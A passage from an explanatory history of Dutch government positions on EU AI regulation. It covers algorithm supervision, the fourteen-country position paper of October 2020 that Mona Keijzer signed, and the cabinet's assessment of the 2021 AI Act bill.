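That study, by Frissen, Van Eck and Drouwen, covered only algorithms used by government, while the Commission's law would also cover those used by companies. Its finding also rested on supervisors' own perceptions. A supervisor can have all the legal powers it needs but too few staff who understand machine learning. The study supports the claim that Dutch authorities had the powers to supervise public bodies, but it does little to show that they could enforce all of a new AI law.

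The cabinet was more careful in its 2021 letter. It still saw no legal gaps "in principle" in the external supervision of public bodies, but found that supervision somewhat fragmented in practice. For the supervision of both government and companies, it wanted more capacity, better cooperation, and regular evaluations so that gaps between supervisors' remits would not leave any algorithm unsupervised. The supervisors had set up a joint working group on AI in spring 2020, and the cabinet planned a round table on the private sector and a new evaluation in 2022.

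On 4 June 2020, a week before the cabinet finished its reply to Brussels, parliament returned to the March debate. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Kunstmatige intelligentie en sleuteltechnologieën*, MPs tabled three motions, none of which asked for a supervisory body. One was about research money and another about a more ambitious national AI strategy. In the third, Buitenweg asked the government to map the risks of companies' more intrusive algorithms, and to see whether its guidelines and impact assessments for public bodies could apply to companies until European legislation arrived.

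Keijzer advised MPs to reject all three. She said research into the subject of Buitenweg's motion was already under way and the results would come in the autumn. She argued that national measures ahead of EU law would be premature, because digital issues almost always cross borders. Buitenweg asked whether the research included impact assessments. Keijzer could not say, so Buitenweg kept her motion for the vote the following Tuesday.

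### Supervisors and sensitive data after 2020

The coalition agreement of December 2021 promised an algorithm supervisor, and the Netherlands got one of sorts in January 2023, when the AP started a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The department identifies risks that cut across sectors, brings supervisors together and helps to explain the rules, while the other authorities keep their own powers. This is close to a compromise between Keijzer and her critics, because there is a central body, as the CDA and D66 had wanted, but not a huge, unwieldy one.

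The cabinet also moved closer to Buitenweg's position on hidden problems, at least for algorithms used by government. In its response to the WRR, it promised a public register of algorithms, which public bodies would eventually have to use by law. They would publish at least their high-risk algorithms, with each algorithm's purpose, its expected consequences and the reasons its use is proportionate. Journalists and researchers could use the register to decide which algorithms to check for bias, though the register itself would not reveal it.

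The AI Act lets member states divide supervision among several authorities. In November 2024 the AP and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure (RDI) advised the cabinet to do so. Product supervisors would also check the AI in the products they already oversee, financial supervisors would cover AI in finance, and the AP would cover most other uses on the high-risk list. The AP and the RDI would coordinate the work. The advice kept Keijzer's principle that supervisors should know their sector. The Act also includes Moorlag's advance check and requires high-risk systems to carry the CE mark he had seen on a phone plug.

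In 2021 the cabinet promised to create a legal basis in the Netherlands for using sensitive data to combat discrimination in algorithms. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It also contains the safeguards that the cabinet had not spelled out in 2020. Providers must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass it on, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.

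In November 2025 the Commission proposed to relax this rule in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. It wanted to extend the permission to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them, and to replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The Dutch request of 2020 had not been limited to high-risk AI either. The package would also postpone the requirements for uses on the high-risk list from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

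## What did Keijzer sign in October 2020, and how did the cabinet judge the 2021 bill?

Four months after the Dutch reply went to Brussels, Mona Keijzer signed a joint position paper urging the European Commission to keep its coming AI law narrow and leave room for innovation. When the Commission published its bill in April 2021, the Dutch cabinet welcomed it but thought its definition of AI covered far too much software.

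### The fourteen countries

*Innovative and Trustworthy AI* is a position paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden.

The signature block lists Keijzer's name and office under "For the Netherlands", so she signed on the country's behalf. She was the only Dutch signatory, whereas the ministers for Justice and the Interior, among others, had signed the June reply with her. None of the other thirteen signatories was a justice minister, and nearly all dealt with business, trade or digital policy, which may help to explain the paper's emphasis on markets.

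The paper is undated, but *Politico* reported on 8 October 2020 that the fourteen countries had sent it to the Commission and that Denmark had taken the initiative. The preparations may go back to the summer, since on 22 June the D9+ (2020), an informal group of digitally advanced EU countries, announced that it would work with other member states on a joint position on AI.

Germany was one of thirteen member states that did not sign. According to Justicia's *EU nations call for ‘soft law solutions’ in future Artificial Intelligence regulation* (2020), the softer approach could conflict with the positions of countries like Germany. But Germany's absence doesn't prove that it disagreed, because it was chairing the Council of the EU, where national ministers negotiate laws, and a chair usually tries to look neutral.

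### What they asked for

The fourteen governments welcomed the Commission's plan for a European AI framework. They wanted a single framework because separate national rules would make it harder for companies to grow across borders.

They wanted the Commission to start from existing law. Research, experiments and pilot projects would help show where that law failed to deal with a risk, and new risk-based legislation would fill those gaps. All AI would still have to comply with laws such as the GDPR, and new requirements should not duplicate old ones.

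The governments wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They argued that the sector and the application were not enough to determine whether a risk was serious. They expected such a method to classify too much AI as high-risk and to reflect only the sectors where people already used AI. They wanted the assessment to also consider how much harm a system could do and how likely that harm was.

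The paper gives no example, but software that sets the dose on a hospital infusion pump illustrates the point. A wrong dose could kill a patient. If the software gets one dose in 1,000 dangerously wrong and the pump delivers it, the risk is serious. If the pump also has a separate limiter that stops all but one in 10,000 of those errors, a dangerous dose gets through only once in 10 million. The sector, the use and the possible harm are the same in both cases, but the second system might not be classed as high-risk.

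The test works best where engineers can measure failure rates, but the developer of a recruitment tool may not know how often it will unfairly reject women until employers have used it for a while. The number of uses also matters. If European hospitals gave 100 million doses a year with the safer pump, about ten patients would still receive a dangerous dose. The governments asked for an "objective methodology" but did not say who would estimate the probabilities, or how unlikely a grave harm had to be before a system no longer counted as high-risk.

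Much of the rest of the paper is about soft law, meaning non-binding instruments. The governments wanted self-regulation, technical standards and voluntary labels to supplement existing legislation. Their main proposal was a voluntary European label that would show citizens, companies and public bodies which applications they could trust. They reasoned that companies would go beyond their legal obligations to win customers' trust, and that European firms could market themselves abroad as the "trustworthy alternative".

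### How it differed from the June reply

Much of this was already Dutch policy. In its assessment of the White Paper, the government had also wanted to examine existing law first, relied on research, experiments and pilots, asked for a narrow scope, and warned against needless burdens. The shared wording is not evidence of who drafted the joint paper.

Both texts reject classification by sector alone, but for different reasons. In June the cabinet worried mostly that similar applications would be treated differently, which can leave people with too little protection as easily as it can burden companies. In October the worry was that too many applications would count as high-risk, which is mainly a problem for companies.

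The fourteen governments named two things to measure in the joint paper, whereas the Dutch cabinet had offered no criteria of its own in its June reply.

The fourteen governments also gave soft law a bigger role than the cabinet had. The cabinet had supported a voluntary label for AI that was not high-risk, and had called self-regulation a possible option for checking high-risk systems. The fourteen governments presented soft law as the general way to encourage trustworthy AI, and did not restrict the label to low-risk applications.

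The joint paper covers rights in much less detail than the cabinet's June reply, which discusses discrimination and gaps in the law at length. The joint paper mentions fundamental rights once, as something that new legislation should protect, and does not mention discrimination, biometric identification or liability. It also does not discuss the duties for high-risk AI, most of which the cabinet had accepted in June.

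Signing the joint paper didn't mean that the Netherlands had changed its mind, because a short text that fourteen governments can all accept leaves out most of what each of them wants. But fourteen countries have more influence in Brussels than one, so Keijzer's signature probably helped the case for light rules more than the June reply had helped the case for closing gaps.

### The critics

EDRi and Access Now, another digital rights organisation, criticised the paper within two weeks. In *Attention EU regulators* (2020), they agreed that the method for assessing risk should be objective, but disagreed that it should keep the number of high-risk systems down. They argued that the reason to identify risks was to protect people's rights.

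The two organisations wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Whoever develops or uses an AI system would have to show, in a mandatory public human rights impact assessment, that it does not violate human rights. The people affected could challenge the assessment. The organisations also wanted to prohibit systems that by their nature infringe fundamental rights.

Their best example was someone who stays away from a protest because the city uses live facial recognition. It is hard to see how this person would "quantify" the loss of freedom, which is a problem for a test based on impact and probability. Thousands of people may each be almost certain to lose a little freedom, but no one can put a figure on that loss.

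Under the fourteen governments' paper, existing law would continue to apply to every system, legislation would deal with the risks existing law missed, and the label would give companies a reason to do more than the law required. EDRi and Access Now were therefore a little unfair when they called the position strongly "anti-regulation".

They had the stronger argument about labels, however. A label informs the buyer, who is often not the person at risk. For example, an employer chooses a recruitment tool, but a rejected applicant may never see its label. Their own proposal has a weakness too, since they wanted the assessment for every application of AI, including those that would rarely justify the work, such as a spam filter.

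### What parliament heard

Keijzer did not mention the joint paper in her letters to parliament around that time. The first, *Geannoteerde agenda* (2020), was her agenda for the informal Telecom Council of 14 and 15 October, a meeting of the EU's telecoms and digital ministers. In it she wrote that the Netherlands wanted to look at existing instruments first. To avoid extra regulatory burdens for start-ups and smaller firms, she preferred "fundamental rights by design", which means building protection into a product from the start.

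On 2 October, six days before the *Politico* report, MPs sent in their questions about the meeting, none of which concerned the joint paper. Keijzer answered on 8 October, the day of the report. When the VVD asked which new rules and instruments were under consideration, she replied, according to the exchange published by the Tweede Kamer, that it was the Commission's turn to make a proposal and that the cabinet had already asked it to avoid needless burdens and stay close to existing law. She did not mention the joint paper, though she easily could have. When GroenLinks asked how she saw the balance between innovation and fundamental rights, she referred the party to the cabinet's position on the EU's digital strategy.

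In her report on the meeting, *Verslag informele Telecomraad* (2020), Keijzer told parliament that many member states had warned against over-regulation and that several had asked for a thorough analysis of whether existing law fell short. She did not name the Netherlands in either group, though she had signed a paper that made both points. She listed it among the countries that stressed trustworthy and excellent European AI. The Commission assured the ministers that it would regulate only where necessary and on the basis of risk analyses.

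### The bill of April 2021

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission presented its bill for the AI Act, together with a revised version of its Coordinated Plan on AI. The bill divided AI into four groups:

- **Prohibited uses.** These included systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, social scoring, and real-time biometric identification by the police in public spaces, with exceptions.
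- **High-risk AI.** Providers would have to meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight, and pass a conformity assessment.
- **AI with transparency duties.** People would have to be told, for example, that they were talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **All other AI.** Companies could adopt voluntary codes of conduct.

The cabinet replied on 31 May with two BNC-fiches, which Foreign Minister Sigrid Kaag sent to parliament, as the foreign minister routinely does with these notes. Parliamentary Paper 22 112 no. 3128 (Kaag's first *Fiche*, 2021) covers the Commission's general communication and the revised plan, and no. 3129 (Kaag's second *Fiche*, 2021) covers the bill itself. The ministries of Economic Affairs, Justice and the Interior were jointly responsible for both, so these too are joint cabinet positions.

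The cabinet welcomed the bill and its aims. It supported stricter duties for high-risk AI and hoped that the EU could set the standard for the rest of the world. It agreed that the EU had the power to make this law and that national rules would fragment the market. In the fiche on the plan, it endorsed the Commission's view that trust and excellence were two sides of the same coin, a phrase the fourteen governments had used in the title of their paper.

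The cabinet also called the bill proportionate and wrote that it went no further than necessary. This was generous, because the cabinet did not know which systems the bill covered and admitted in the same fiche that it could not yet say exactly what the implications would be.

### Definitions and bans

The cabinet's main objection was to the definition of AI. The Commission had included classical statistics, decision trees and search methods as well as machine learning. The cabinet feared that every algorithmic information system could count as AI, including many that neither scientists nor the public would call AI. It understood why the Commission wanted to go beyond self-learning systems, but expected heavy administrative costs.

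A broad definition is less worrying because the heavier duties applied only to systems that were also on the high-risk list. They would not have applied to a decision tree that sorts a shop's stock, for example. Public bodies had more to worry about, since the list consisted largely of public-sector uses and many public bodies use simple rule-based software. There is a case for including such software, because a simple formula can discriminate as much as a complex one.

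The cabinet also wanted to know who counted as a "provider", the party with most of the duties. The bill did not make clear whether a municipality that builds a system for its own officials and never sells it is a provider or only a user. The cabinet planned to press for an answer at the start of the negotiations.

The cabinet had become stricter on biometrics. In 2020 it had objected to treating biometric identification as automatically high-risk. It now agreed with the Commission that real-time identification in public was a very serious infringement of fundamental rights and should be limited as far as possible, though it could imagine a few future cases in which the police might need it. The Commission's ban was narrower than its earlier high-risk category, which made it easier to accept.

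The cabinet also accepted the other bans but found their wording open to several interpretations. It had avoided the subject when GroenLinks raised it in 2020. It was broadly positive about the transparency duties, and asked whether the developer or the online platform would have to inform people, and whether informing them was enough to prevent harm.

### Costs, checks and supervision

The Commission estimated that compliance would cost the developer of a high-risk system about €10,000, against an average development cost of €170,000. The fiche puts the increase at roughly 4 to 5 percent, although those two figures give nearly 6 percent. Organisations using such a system would pay another €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These estimates excluded audits and the cost of delay while a company waited for an assessment. The cabinet thought the real costs would be higher, especially for small firms.

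The cabinet welcomed "regulatory sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies can test a system with guidance from the supervisor before selling it. It wanted clear conditions for taking part. It also asked when a change to a system would count as "substantial" and so require a new conformity assessment. For example, a company that retrains its recruitment tool every month needs to know whether it must have the tool reassessed each time.

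The cabinet no longer proposed self-regulation as an alternative to the conformity assessment. It still wanted the assessment to fit with existing ones, such as the GDPR's impact assessment and product safety checks. For some public services, it wanted to weigh the pros and cons of a different system.

The cabinet still thought existing authorities should supervise AI within their own fields, and it was pleased that the bill allowed this. It doubted that 1 to 25 extra full-time staff per country, the Commission's estimate, would be enough. The bill gave member states only three months to set up supervision. The cabinet wanted much longer, and the adopted Act allowed a year.

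The cabinet also opposed letting the Commission amend parts of the law, such as the list of high-risk uses, for an indefinite period. It liked the flexibility but wanted a fixed term with tacit renewal. The adopted Act sets a five-year term, also with tacit renewal.

The bill gave citizens no new rights. The cabinet accepted that creating rights was not the bill's purpose, but it wanted other laws, such as consumer law, to provide them, and it wanted people to know how to get redress. The EU later put some of these rights in the Act, including a right to complain to a supervisor and, for many high-risk systems, a right to an explanation of a decision.

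The bill already met one request from 2020 by letting developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to counter bias, although the fiche does not mention this.

### What became of the learning approach

In 2020 the learning approach was a way to find out whether new law was necessary. By May 2021 the cabinet had decided that it was. It wrote in the fiche that experience with AI and existing law showed a need for new rules and instruments, but it cited no pilot as evidence.

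The cabinet kept the term but gave it a more modest role. It asked the Commission to clarify the bill where possible and otherwise to leave room for learning, so that lawmakers could adjust the rules if practice required it. This is easier to defend than the 2020 version because people have legal protection while the learning goes on. The cabinet also supported the Commission's plan to review the high-risk list every year and evaluate the whole law after three years.

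The childcare benefits scandal may have contributed to the change. Rutte's cabinet had resigned over it in January 2021 and was now a caretaker government. After the scandal, it would have been hard to argue that the state needed more experiments before it accepted binding rules. But the fiche does not mention the scandal, and the cabinet also had less reason to question the need for a law once there was a concrete bill to assess.

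In the fiche, the cabinet did not repeat two of the fourteen countries' demands, that high-risk AI should be the exception and that there should be a test of impact and probability. The Commission had partly adopted that test in the bill, which required it to consider both the severity and the probability of harm before adding a use to the high-risk list.

### Keijzer's last months in office

Keijzer dealt with the bill at one formal Telecom Council, on 4 June 2021. Her agenda letter, *Geannoteerde agenda formele Telecomraad 4 juni* (2021), listed it as an item on which the ministers would receive information. The ministers were also to discuss the Commission's digital targets for 2030, partly in connection with the bill, and Keijzer wrote that the cabinet wanted those plans to pay more attention to AI.

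Keijzer's report on the meeting, *Verslag formele Telecomraad 4 juni 2021*, is the clearest statement on the bill under her own signature. She wrote that the Netherlands had supported the Commission's approach to "trustworthy, human-centric and excellent AI", with which the EU could set the global standard. This closely follows the fiche, which also mentions the global standard. Keijzer attributed the Dutch statement to "the Netherlands" throughout and added no opinion of her own. She also reported that other member states had again raised the burden on smaller companies and the danger of over-regulation.

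Keijzer was dismissed before the cabinet had to defend its view of the bill in parliament. MPs submitted written questions about the fiche on 10 September 2021, about two weeks before she left. On 30 September, Stef Blok, the Minister of Economic Affairs, signed the letter about the next meeting, *Geannoteerde agenda informele Telecomraad 14 oktober 2021*. The cabinet answered the MPs' questions on 15 October. In the exchange published by the Tweede Kamer, it supported the risk-based approach and the division into four groups.

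The dispute over the definition of AI lasted until late 2022, when the member states agreed on a common text for their negotiations with the European Parliament. The Dutch government (2022) told parliament that it intended to accept this text and that the text reflected most of its points, including the one about the definition.
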